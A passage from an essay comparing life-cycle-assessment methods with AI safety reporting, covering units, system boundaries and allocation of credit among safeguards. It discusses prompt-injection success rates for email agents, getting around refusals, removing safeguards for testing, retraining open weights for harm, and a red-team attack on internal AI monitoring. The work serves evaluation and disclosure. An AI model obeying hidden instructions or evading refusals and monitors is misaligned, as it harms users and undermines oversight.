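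### What ISO asks of a public comparison

ISO 14044, the companion to ISO 14040, contains the detailed requirements for life-cycle assessments. Its strictest requirements apply to public claims that a product is environmentally better than, or as good as, a competing product with the same function. To make such a claim, a company must compare both products on the same functional unit, with equivalent boundaries, data quality and methods. If one product does something extra, the analysts must account for that or explain why they left it out. They must compare environmental effects category by category, without combining them into a single weighted score, and check how much the result depends on uncertain data and assumptions. A panel of at least three reviewers, chaired by an independent expert, then examines the study. The panel may include competitors and campaign groups.

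Equal function is the most useful of these requirements for AI. An email agent that refuses to open attachments will resist many hidden instructions, but it can't process the bank's loan applications. The bank would be comparing two different services if it compared this agent with one that opens attachments. A fair comparison would either leave attachments out for both agents or count the unfinished applications against the agent that can't process them. The ban on weighting is also useful because it would stop a developer from advertising a model as the "safest" based on an average in which good privacy results offset bad results on biological weapons.

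Panel review is harder to apply to AI disclosures. Developers publish model reports on or near the day of release, and OpenAI amended its report on Astra three times within a month. No panel could review every figure at that speed. But most figures in a model report aren't used to claim that the model beats a rival's. It would be reasonable to require a panel only when a company publicly claims that its model is as safe as a competitor's or safer, and to ask for disclosure of the method in all other cases.

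These rules did not end the arguments over products. In a 2012 position paper, the European consumer organisation ANEC blamed "numerous subjective choices" for heated disputes over comparative studies, and argued that another layer of rules could not remove them. ANEC seems right about the choice of question, since no standard can determine whether a legislator should care more about landfills or water. But once people agree on a question, a rule can at least stop each side from choosing its own unit.

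### The functional unit

The functional unit has to measure a service, such as drying 1,000 pairs of hands, rather than an amount of product. In the Environmental Protection Agency guide's example, six square feet of one wall insulation may block twice as much heat as six square feet of another at the same thickness. The analyst therefore has to work out how thick each material must be to reduce heat flow by the same amount. If products wear out at different rates, the unit also needs a period of time, such as 25 years for a window.

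The choice of unit can easily change which type of diaper compares better. Lehrburger and colleagues estimated the water each type uses, after allowing for recycling within factories. The figures below for cloth are for the average mix of home and commercial washing. Dividing them by the study's 1.72 diapers per change gives the water used per diaper.

| Net water use, in gallons | Disposable | Cloth |
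|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 diapers | 1,980 | 1,858 |
| Per 1,000 diaper changes | 1,980 | 3,196 |

Cloth diapers do better than disposables when compared per diaper, but worse when compared per change. A change is clearly the better unit, since putting two cloth diapers on a baby at once doesn't provide twice the service. But if disposables absorb more, parents may change them less often, and only a unit such as a day of diapering would show this. Arthur D. Little used a weekly unit that could have captured the difference, but assumed the same number of changes for both products, even though other sources had estimated fewer for disposables.

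The same problem can arise with AI agents. Suppose agent A reads 10 emails to complete a typical task and has a 0.1% chance of obeying a hidden instruction in each. Agent B reads 30 emails for the same task, with a 0.05% chance for each. B is half as likely to obey a hidden instruction in any one email, but it has about a 1.5% chance of going wrong per completed task, compared with about 1% for A. If the developers reported only the rate per email, their figures would be accurate, but the bank would buy B, the agent more likely to go wrong on each task.

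### Candidate units for AI

No unit will suit every claim about AI safety. These are the main candidates.

| Unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Test question | Cheap and repeatable, and anyone with the questions can put them to a rival model | The average depends on the mix of questions, which attackers won't follow |
| Attempt | Easy to count | One pasted sentence and a week of automated searching can both count as an attempt |
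| Attacker with a fixed budget | Close to what people fear about misuse | Expensive, and depends on whom the testers recruit |
| Token or dollar spent | Puts short and long attacks on one scale | Models use tokens differently, and prices change |
| Completed task | Matches what a buyer pays for | Needs agreed tasks, and says little about deliberate misuse |
| Million real conversations | Reflects actual use | Unavailable before release, and depends on the users and on how well the developer detects harm |

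Test questions are the most common unit and probably the most misleading for misuse. For example, Anthropic's coding agent refused a set of 61 malicious requests 90.3% of the time. The other 9.7% could mean that every request gets through about once in ten tries, or that six requests get through nearly every time and the other 55 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the six has a reliable tool.

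For deliberate misuse, an attacker with a fixed budget seems the best unit. A developer might report the share of security professionals who, with 20 hours, $500 and no inside knowledge, got the model to produce a working exploit. This is much closer to the question a release decision depends on. The developer also has to say how determined an attacker it has in mind. But few developers can afford to recruit hundreds of specialists, and a talented group of 20 might break a model that an average group of 20 could not.

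A completed task is a better unit for the bank. It accounts for agents that read more or take more steps than they need, and an agent can't look safe by refusing to work. The task list would have to include attacks at a realistic rate, or the results would be nearly all zeros. If the testers raise the rate of attacks to get useful numbers, they should publish the rate they used so that the bank can adjust the results to the rate in its own inbox.

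Real conversations are a poor unit for comparing companies, partly because developers differ in how much harm they detect. Suppose two models each have 100 harmful conversations per million. If one developer's monitoring catches 90 of them and the other's catches 30, the developer with better monitoring will report a rate three times as high. Users differ too, since a model for vetted security researchers will get more hacking requests than a homework assistant. This unit works better for tracking one product over time, provided the developer keeps the same detector and its customers don't change much.

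### Token budgets

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Agents working on a long problem may use millions of them. An agent with a higher token limit can try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes, so a score for an agent's abilities means little unless the limit is reported with it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this with its measure of hacking ability. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete alone with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models limited to 2.5 million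 tokens per task. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat this trend and succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set. The institute said that without the token limit, success rates would be so high that it could no longer calculate reliable time horizons.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore helps keep the test hard enough to measure anything. That justifies keeping it when tracking a trend, where the conditions need to stay the same, but not when setting a threshold, because real attackers can use more tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, 2.5 million tokens would cost $25, which is very little to spend on breaking into a company.

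The token limit can also change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose model A completes 40% of the tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 45% with 25 million, while model B completes 30% and 70% at the same limits. A test at only the lower limit would rank A as more dangerous, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about well-funded attackers. Testers can avoid this by reporting results at several limits, up to the highest they can afford, and stating whether success was still rising at that point.

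One model may need twice as many tokens as another to do the same work, and measuring in dollars partly corrects for this. However, a dollar measure also depends on prices, so a developer could make its model look more dangerous by cutting the price. For misuse this is arguably correct, because the attack has become cheaper. But it would confuse a reader who wanted to know whether the model itself had changed, so reports should give both the number of tokens used and the price per token on the day of the test.

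### Converting between numbers of attempts

Developers often report attacks over different numbers of attempts, and readers will want to convert one figure into the other. Sometimes this is easy. In the UK institute's tests, Help Net Security reports, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If those rates are accurate and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 99% for Mythos Preview and 83% for GPT-5.5. The first model looks twice as capable per attempt and only somewhat more capable to an attacker who can try five times. (Ten attempts are too few to fix either rate precisely.)

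That conversion works because both models were tested on the same single task. Most safety tests average over many cases, where a case is one thing an attacker wants the model to do, such as forwarding last month's messages. Suppose developer A reports that 1% of attempts against its model succeed, while developer B reports that attackers succeed within 40 attempts in 20% of cases. Which model is safer?

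If attempts are independent and all cases are equally hard, the earlier formula for repeated attacks gives A a rate of 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, within 40 attempts. Working backwards from B's rate within 40 attempts gives 1 − 0.80^(1/40), or about 0.56% per attempt. On these assumptions, B is safer by either measure.

But cases are rarely equally hard, and A's average of 1% could come from very different models.

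| How A's successes are spread | A's average per attempt | Cases that fall within 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 1% chance | 1% | 33% |
| Half the cases have a 2% chance, the rest none | 1% | 28% |
| One case in 20 has a 20% chance, the rest none | 1% | 5% |
| One case in 100 always falls, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

B's 20% lies in the middle of this range, so A could be either more or less safe than B, and no formula can determine which from the two published figures. The 33% is a maximum because repeated successes on the same case count only once, and an even spread across cases produces the fewest repeats. B's rate per attempt is also uncertain. It could be as low as 0.56%, if all its cases are equally vulnerable, or as high as 20%, if a fifth of its cases fail on every attempt and the rest never fail.

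Developers could solve this by publishing results for each case. If testers make *n* attempts on a case and *c* of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, if one of 100 attempts succeeds, the chance for 40 attempts is 40%. Averaging over all the cases gives A's rate within 40 attempts, which readers can compare with B's. Developers could avoid revealing the attacks by publishing only how many cases had no successes, how many had one, and so on.

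Even this assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers who learn from each failure could push A above 33%. The assumption also fails in the other direction when testers repeat the same prompt to a model whose settings make it give the same answer each time, because 40 attempts then amount to one. A report should therefore state whether the attacker could see earlier results and change the attack.

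The bank has this problem with OpenAI's figure for Astra, which is 8.5% within 15 attempts. If that figure is an average over cases and the attempts are independent, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% per attempt, and from 8.5% to about 45% within 100 attempts. An agent that reads a bank's email may face 100 attempts quickly.

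## Deciding what counts as the system under test

The bank's email agent combines a language model with a filter that screens what the model reads, software that passes it emails and carries out its instructions, and the developer's monitoring of accounts for abuse. A developer could test the model alone, the whole system or something in between, and each choice could give a different figure for the same risk. Practitioners of life-cycle assessment call this choosing the system boundary, and researchers have spent more than 25 years estimating how much falls outside it.

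### Where a life-cycle study stops

A "cradle to gate" study covers a product from raw materials until it leaves the factory, and a "cradle to grave" study adds use and disposal. The shorter study may be enough for comparing two steel beams that will do the same job for the same length of time, but it would be useless for comparing boilers, which burn nearly all their fuel after they are sold.

Declarations for construction products use codes to show the boundary. In the European standard EN 15804 (SIST 2019), stages A1 to A3 cover making the product, A4 and A5 the construction process, B1 to B7 its use, and C1 to C4 its end of life. Module D separately covers benefits and burdens beyond the boundary, such as the value of steel that is later recycled. A reader who sees "A1–A3" next to a figure knows that the figure leaves out demolition. The German declaration programme operator IBU (2026)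 also has rules for describing the boundary in the report behind each declaration.

Building Transparency's *EPD Comparability* explains that EC3, a tool for comparing environmental product declarations, normally covers only the production stages (A1 to A3), on the assumption that products in the same category are mostly alike in use and disposal. For insulation, it adds installation (A5) and use (B1), because the gases used to foam it can escape during those stages and many of them warm the climate. A narrow boundary is therefore fine if the missing stages are about the same for every product, but someone has to check those stages first.

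### How small omissions add up

Even within a stage, analysts don't trace every input, such as the paper in the factory's printers. According to Building Transparency, a common cut-off rule lets them leave out up to 1% of the energy and 1% of the weight of materials in each process. But a product can have thousands of small inputs that add up, and analysts can't be sure an input is small without measuring it. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) wrote in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* that analysts typically have no scientific basis for their cut-offs.

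The resulting loss is called truncation error. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, estimated that it can be around 50%. He used national statistics on what each industry buys from every other. If the matrix *A* holds these purchases per unit of output, a product's total emissions are its industry's direct emissions, plus those of its suppliers, plus those of their suppliers, and so on:

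total = *b*(*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …)*y*

Here *b* is each industry's emissions per unit of output, *I* is the identity matrix and *y* is the product bought. A conventional study covers only the first few terms of the series, whereas the statistics let an analyst sum all of it.

In Lenzen's *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, which uses Australian data, going two layers back means examining about 10,000 supply chains, yet captures only 50% to 80% of the total for most industries. For electricity generation, one layer captures nearly all of it. This unevenness is worse for comparisons than the average loss. Suppose a study finds 100 grams of emissions for a glass bottle and 70 for a plastic one, but captures 80% of the glass total and 50% of the plastic. The true figures are 125 and 140, so the plastic bottle has higher emissions, and the study ranks the two wrongly despite stopping at the same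 layer for both.

Yang and colleagues objected in 2017 that industry statistics introduce their own error by lumping different products together. In their model of a five-sector economy that makes popcorn, this error was larger than the truncation error. Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, replied that the industries in that model hardly buy from one another. They measured this with the dominant eigenvalue of *A*, which is roughly the size of each distant layer relative to the one before. It was 0.12 in the popcorn model and 0.67 in their own version of it, compared with 0.39 for Rwanda and 0.82 for Italy. If every layer were a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, stopping after the product's own emissions and two layers of suppliers would omit *r*³ of the total, or 0.2% for the original model and 30% for their version.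 Pomponi and Lenzen calculated losses of under 1% and about 41%.

They are convincing about how interconnected real economies are, but less convincing about which method is more accurate. They report that leaving corn farming out of their version causes an error of 70.8%, while merging corn with wheat causes a nearly equal error of 70.0%.

Later work suggests that the average loss is often smaller than 50%. *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022) reports that filling gaps in a large database with industry statistics had raised the average climate impact by 14% to 32%. The database's entry for making an electric car, for example, included no research services or computers. Filling more gaps produced increases ranging from a few percent to threefold, depending on the process and the type of impact. *Truncation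 Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) found that estimates of the loss depend heavily on modelling choices, and that stricter cut-off rules reduce the loss only a little.

The size of the loss is still in dispute, but small omissions clearly can add up, and add up to more for some products than for others. Both problems are likely to affect safety reports too, and omissions are harder to interpret in AI safety tests. Nearly everything a life-cycle study leaves out would have raised the total, so readers at least know that the figure is too low. A safety test might leave out a tool that makes an agent more dangerous or a filter that makes it safer, so readers may not know whether the result overstates or understates the risk.

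### Energy per prompt

The AI industry's own environmental figures depend partly on what is counted as the system. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. It also gives a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, based on a method closer to that of earlier studies. The boundary explains only part of this 2.4-fold difference, because the narrower figure also covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers.

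| Watt-hours per median prompt | Most efficient tenth of data centers | All data centers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in active use | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 |

In either column, the wider boundary multiplies the result by about 1.7. The choice of data centers accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. The choice of boundary therefore has a large effect, though most readers would never notice it.

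Elsworth and colleagues list what even the wide figure leaves out and why. They exclude outside networks and users' devices because Google doesn't control them, ignore networking inside the data center because they estimate it to be negligible, and leave training to future work. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours, he didn't say what the figure covered. Nobody can tell from the two numbers which company's prompts use less energy. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) adds that the two companies may not be measuring the same kind of workload.

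The term "life-cycle" doesn't settle which stages a study covers. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, found that some use the term for training and everyday use alone, while others include data collection or chip manufacturing. Safety reports use the word "model" just as loosely.

### Which version, and how much of the product

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may test several. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer warning and time to prepare safeguards, but the results are a poor guide to the released model because later training can add abilities as well as refusals. A table that mixes checkpoints is even more misleading. If the hacking score comes from an early version and the refusal rate from the final one, the table describes a weak, well-behaved model that never existed. Developers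 should therefore name the checkpoint beside each result.

The developer also has to decide whether to test the weights alone or the product that customers use. Testing the weights alone is right for a claim about what a thief could do with the model, because someone who steals the weights doesn't get the developer's filters. The bank needs results for the product. Most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and answers, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), and benchmark scores often fail to predict what happens in deployment.

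A product may contain several models, so testing one of them may not show how the whole product behaves. *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole deployed systems, describes a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. The router can be accurate on average and still send the most dangerous requests to the cheap model. Suppose the better model mishandles 1% of dangerous requests and the cheap one 20%, and the router sends 30% of dangerous requests to the cheap one. The product then mishandles 6.7% of dangerous requests, but testing only the better model would give a rate of 1%.

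### Safeguards on and off

Whether the safeguards are on can change which model looks safer. Here are invented attack success rates for two models:

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 2% |
| Model B | 8% | 4% |

B's underlying model is harder to attack, but A's product is safer. The bank should use the right-hand column, and a regulator worried about stolen weights should use the left-hand one. If each developer publishes only one number, A's with safeguards off and B's with them on, the bank sees 20% for A and 4% for B and buys the less safe product. The bank has the same problem with Gray Swan's results for Claude and Astra.

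Leaving safeguards on can also hide a dangerous ability. A model that can correctly answer 80% of a set of virology questions but refuses half of them at random would score 40%. Someone who finds a way around the refusals has a model that scores 80%. Developers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, to measure what a model can do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, deals with this well. It requires developers to say which safeguards were in place for each version they tested, and how far refusals affected the results. A developer that removed safeguards instead of trying to get around them has to label that version and show its results alongside those for the protected model. Prompt-injection and cyberattack tests should follow the same rule. (How much of A's improvement to credit to each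 safeguard is a separate problem.)

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that turning safeguards off makes the test itself riskier, and the harm can reach organisations that have nothing to do with the test. Some safeguards also can't be classed as simply on or off. A developer may need days of activity to spot and ban an abusive account, so a test that lasts a few minutes can't assess account monitoring, and it would be misleading to call that safeguard "on."

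### Tools and scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that divides up its work, gives it tools and feeds back the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

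Individual scores changed much more than the averages. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. No standard correction could convert a bare model's score into an agent's, because it would have to raise one model's score and lower another's.

But much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from the test's multiple-choice format. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so the copies answered as if it were open-ended. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could move scores by about 5 to 20 points even without map-reduce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds make models behave worse, and stronger evidence that benchmark scores are fragile. It also didn't cover catastrophic risks. Whichever explanation is right,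 a developer that sells an agent can't rely on scores for the bare model and should test the agent with its scaffold.

Tools also matter because they limit what an agent can do. An agent that can read email but not send anything can't forward last month's messages, even if someone tricks it into trying. The bank needs a test with the tools it plans to switch on. A claim about what a criminal could do with the model needs a test with the best tools a criminal could get, because a test with fewer will make the model look safer than it is.

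### Fine-tuned and open-weight versions

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further for a particular job, or train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The original model's safety results may not hold for these versions, which may refuse harmful requests less reliably after the extra training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would tick whether they tested safety after distillation or tuning, compared the results with the base model's, and looked for any decline. Ticked boxes are weak evidence, but buyers who saw one left empty would at least know that the safety results may belong to a different model.

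When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train the refusals out. Testing the version as released then supports a claim about ordinary users only. A claim that the weights are safe to publish needs a test in which someone has seriously tried to retrain the model for harm. (A developer that prepares a special version just for the test is gaming it, not choosing a boundary.)

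### Use inside the company

All these choices concern the model once outsiders have it, but a developer's own staff use it first. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that this stage may be riskier than release because the model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Staff may also use helpful-only versions, and outsiders have little chance to examine any of this. A report on the released product could therefore be accurate and still omit the period when the model may have posed the greatest risk.

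Laws in California and New York require developers to report on these risks but leave the contents mostly to them, and the guide tries to fill the gap. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. The developer then has to argue that using it is acceptably safe, with evidence on three points:

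- Means: could the model cause serious harm without anyone noticing?
- Motive: is it inclined to?
- Opportunity: would its permissions and the company's monitoring let it?

The same questions apply to employees who might misuse the model or steal it. Delaney and colleagues want most of the evidence presented as a comparison with public models, since the issue is how much risk the internal model adds. This is sensible, but it means that as public models become more dangerous, a more dangerous internal model can pass.

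The scope of "internal use" isn't settled either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the work the model does, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the model is also on sale. A public model with ordinary permissions that writes training data is in scope under this definition, but probably not under the guide's. Two companies could therefore both say they had covered internal use and mean different systems.

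Testing this stage can turn up problems that a product test would miss. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member at METR, an outside evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic uses for its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Developers have good reason not to publish such details, because they could help a malicious employee. The guide recommends sending information on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, so readers of a public report may learn only that the annex exists.

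### Updates after the test

A safety result describes a product as it was on a particular date. The guide doesn't require a new assessment for minor changes alone to an internal system, such as one new tool, a bug fix or an edited system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This cut-off rule can fail in the same way as the rule for small flows. If each of 20 updates raised the attack success rate by 3% of its current value, none would seem worth a retest, but together they would raise it by about 80%.

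Delaney and colleagues recognize the problem and use quarterly reports as a safeguard. Released products need a similar one. A developer could run a short, fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the full evaluation once the results drift too far. The developer should measure drift from the last full evaluation, because comparing each update only with the previous one would never reveal the 80%.

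### A boundary statement

The obvious objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Two checkpoints, safeguards on and off, three sets of tools, and original and fine-tuned versions make 24. Requiring tests of them all could delay a report until after the bank has bought its agent, or lead the developer to test everything badly.

This is a good reason not to require every test, but developers can still be required to say what they left out, which takes a line or two per item. Delaney and colleagues let developers reuse recent results from expensive tests and skip evidence that wouldn't be informative, provided they explain why. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether something was left out deliberately or overlooked. METR gave one in its assessment of GPT-5, stating that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

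Still, readers can't tell from a stated exclusion how much it matters, and the developer may not know either. Ward and colleagues suggest using industry statistics to find the large omissions, so that analysts can concentrate on those. A developer could do something similar by making 50 attempts on each of the 24 combinations, then testing more thoroughly wherever the results change a lot. The first round would take 1,200 attempts, fewer than the number of attacks in one version of Gray Swan's test. Fifty attempts per combination would miss small differences but should catch a jump from 5% to 30%.

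A boundary statement for the bank's agent might look like the table below. The claim is about how often hidden instructions in emails cause the agent, as sold on October 1, to leak messages. Items marked "Excluded" are outside that claim, but any item marked "Untested" falls within it and could make it wrong.

| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Included | Customers receive this version |
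| Filter against hidden instructions | Included, with results on and off | The "off" result shows the risk if the filter fails |
| Standard scaffold with email and calendar tools | Included | This is the default setup |
| Tools that customers add | Untested | They vary too much, so customers should run their own tests |
| Account monitoring | Untested | It works over days and the test lasts minutes |
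| Fine-tuned versions | Excluded | Customers can't fine-tune this product |
| Internal use before release | Excluded | The developer reports on this separately to the regulator |
| Updates after October 1 | Excluded | The claim is for one date; a full retest is due by January 1 |

The bank should start with the untested rows, particularly if it plans to connect the agent to its own payment system. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both published a table like this, the bank could also have seen from one row that the two prompt-injection tests used different safeguards, without searching hundreds of pages.

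## Dividing credit and risk among components and parties

The bank can learn from a boundary statement that a filter was on during a test, but not how much of the result to credit to the filter. The bank may care about that, particularly if the filter comes from another company and costs extra. Life-cycle analysts call this kind of division "allocation" and have argued about it for decades.

### One plant, two products

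Suppose a chemical plant emits 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide while making 8 kilograms of product A, which sells for 1 euro per kilogram, and 2 kilograms of product B, which sells for 10 euros per kilogram. A customer who buys only A wants to know how much of the carbon dioxide to attribute to that product.

| Rule | A's share (kg) | B's share (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| By mass | 80 | 20 |
| By sales value | 29 | 71 |

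A makes up 80% of the weight but only 8 of the 28 euros in sales. The argument for dividing the pollution by mass is that the shares don't change with market prices. If it were divided by value and B's price halved, A's share would rise from 29 to 44 kilograms, even though the plant was running exactly as before. The argument for dividing by value is that the plant may exist only because B is profitable, in which case dividing by mass assigns most of the pollution to a cheap by-product.

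ISO 14044 ranks the ways to handle emissions shared by two products. Analysts should avoid allocation where they can, either by splitting the process into parts (if one oven dries only product A, its emissions belong to A) or by expanding the system to include both products. Otherwise, they should divide the emissions based on a physical relationship, meaning how much the emissions change when the plant makes more of one product, and use price or other relationships only as a last resort.

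The standard doesn't necessarily rank mass above price. Mass is a physical relationship in the sense the standard intends only if an extra kilogram of A adds 10 kilograms of emissions, and it may not. Roland Geyer, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts mass in the last group alongside price. In slides from 2014, he describes the physical step as widely misunderstood and mostly inapplicable.

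"Expanding the system" has also caused trouble because it has two meanings. Heijungs, Allacker and colleagues (2021), in *System Expansion and Substitution in LCA*, explain that analysts can take it literally and report 100 kilograms for the two products together, which doesn't help someone who buys only A. Or they can use substitution, which subtracts the emissions that another producer would have caused by making B. A is then assigned 70 kilograms if the other producer would have emitted 30, but only 40 if it would have emitted 60, so the result still depends on which producer the analyst chooses.

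Weidema argued in a 2014 blog post, *ISO system expansion = substitution*, that ISO's life-cycle assessment standard had always used "system expansion" to mean substitution. ISO adopted that reading in a 2020 amendment. Heijungs and colleagues objected that the amendment rules out the literal meaning of system expansion, which needs no extra data, and they wanted the standard to list both.

### Shares and consequences

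The ranking also doesn't distinguish between attributional and consequential studies. Attributional shares for every product in the world should in theory add up to the world's emissions, whereas consequential results, which estimate what a decision changes, don't have to add up to any particular total.

Consequential and attributional studies can give very different answers about the same plant. If the plant runs to meet demand for B and throws away any A it can't sell, buying a kilogram of A causes no extra production, so a consequential study would assign it nothing. An attributional study that divides emissions by value would still assign A its 29 kilograms. A customer deciding whether to buy A needs the consequential answer, while a company adding up the footprint of everything it bought last year needs the attributional one.

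Consequential studies depend on predictions about markets, which are often poor. Soybeans yield both oil for biodiesel and meal for animal feed, so an analyst who studies the fuel has to guess which other feed the extra meal will replace. (Studies of corn ethanol have the same problem.)

The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *ILCD Handbook* (2010) has analysts first classify their question by whether it supports a decision about one product, supports a policy large enough to change what factories get built, or is only for keeping accounts. Classifying by purpose seems better than using a single ranking for all purposes, and it would suit AI disclosures too.

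### Timber under the same rules

A sawmill turns a log into planks, chips and bark, so environmental declarations for timber must divide the impacts among these products, which is called allocation. In a 2020 paper, Linkosalmi and other researchers found that the choice among permitted allocation methods changed the results for timber products by 2% to 33%, depending on the environmental effect.

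EPD-Norge, the Norwegian organisation that publishes declarations, found the same problem in its own collection. Its *Important notice concerning EPDs for wood and wood-based products* (2024) describes two "schools" that both comply with the rules but whose results for the same product system can differ by around 15% to 30%. One school treats everything that leaves the forest for industry as a single product, roundwood. The other separates saw logs from cheaper pulpwood and assigns the saw logs more of the burden. The schools also divide transport emissions differently, one by mass and the other by value. As a result, one school attributes about 1.15 cubic metres of roundwood to each cubic metre of sawn wood, and the other about 1.7.

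Changes in prices also affect the results. In EPD-Norge's example, the burden assigned to a cubic metre of pulpwood fell from 78% of the roundwood average in 2019 to 58% in 2021, as saw logs became more expensive and pulpwood cheaper. *Harmonisation of the Environmental Product Declarations for Wood Products* also lists by-product allocation and volatile prices among the reasons that declarations are hard to compare. Linkosalmi, Schwarzschachner and Valtonen, who wrote it, all work for Stora Enso, which sells wood products, but every declaration they studied had passed third-party verification. Verifiers check whether a calculation follows the rules, so they can't make declarations comparable when the rules permit more than one answer.

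A new edition of the European wood standard, published in Sweden as SIS's *Round and sawn timber* (2026), defines allocation procedures for processes with several outputs. The rules based on the old edition remain valid until January 6, 2027, according to EPD International's *Wood and wood-based products for use in construction (EN 16485)* (2026), so until then buyers may have to compare declarations based on both editions. EPD-Norge recommended that manufacturers state which allocation method they used, and suggested that they could also show how the choice affects the result.

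### Recycling credit

Recycling adds the risk that two companies will claim the same benefit. In Geyer's example, making a kilogram of new steel emits 2.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide and recycling a kilogram of scrap emits 0.7. One company makes product A from new steel, and when A wears out, another makes product B from the scrap. Leaving disposal aside, the two products together emit 2.9 kilograms, compared with 4.4 if both had used new steel. The companies can divide the 2.9 kilograms between them in several ways.

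| Method | A (kg) | B (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled content: the user of scrap gets the benefit | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Avoided burden: the supplier of scrap gets the benefit | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Half each | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Each company picks the method that favours it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

In the last row, more than half of the emissions go uncounted, even though each company has used a recognised method and a reviewer who saw only one of the two reports would have no reason to object. To prevent this, the avoided burden method has to add 1.5 kilograms to B's total for its scrap, which cancels the credit that A received.

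Double counting is more likely when rule books differ. Geyer gives the example of a steel component whose category rules require the avoided burden method, installed in a building whose rules require the recycled content method. The British and Greenhouse Gas Protocol standards he compares accept either method, depending on the circumstances, while the European Commission's guide uses the half-and-half method. Renewable electricity certificates can cause similar double claims.

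### Layered safeguards

The safeguards in an AI product with several of them also produce a joint result. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a model that would comply with all of them if it had no safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse, add a filter, or do both.

| Refusals | Filter | Requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1,000 |
| On | Off | 100 |
| Off | On | 100 |
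| On | On | 20 |

The refusals and the filter together stop 980 requests. If we count the refusals first, they get credit for 900 and the filter for the remaining 80, and if we count the filter first, the numbers are reversed. The two safeguards perform identically in this test, so the difference in credit comes entirely from the order of counting.

A fairer method is to average each safeguard's credit over the possible orders, which gives each one (900 + 80) ÷ 2, or 490. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the right total, and equal contributors get equal shares, so this is probably the best available way to split the credit.

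But the split is of little use to the bank. In another product, the refusals alone might let 500 requests through, the filter alone 500, and the two together 20. Whichever safeguard is counted first gets credit for stopping 500 and the other for 480, so the average is again 490 each. If the filter breaks, the first product goes from 20 harmful answers to 100, while the second goes from 20 to 500. The first product is much safer to rely on, but a report that gave only the total and the split would make them look the same.

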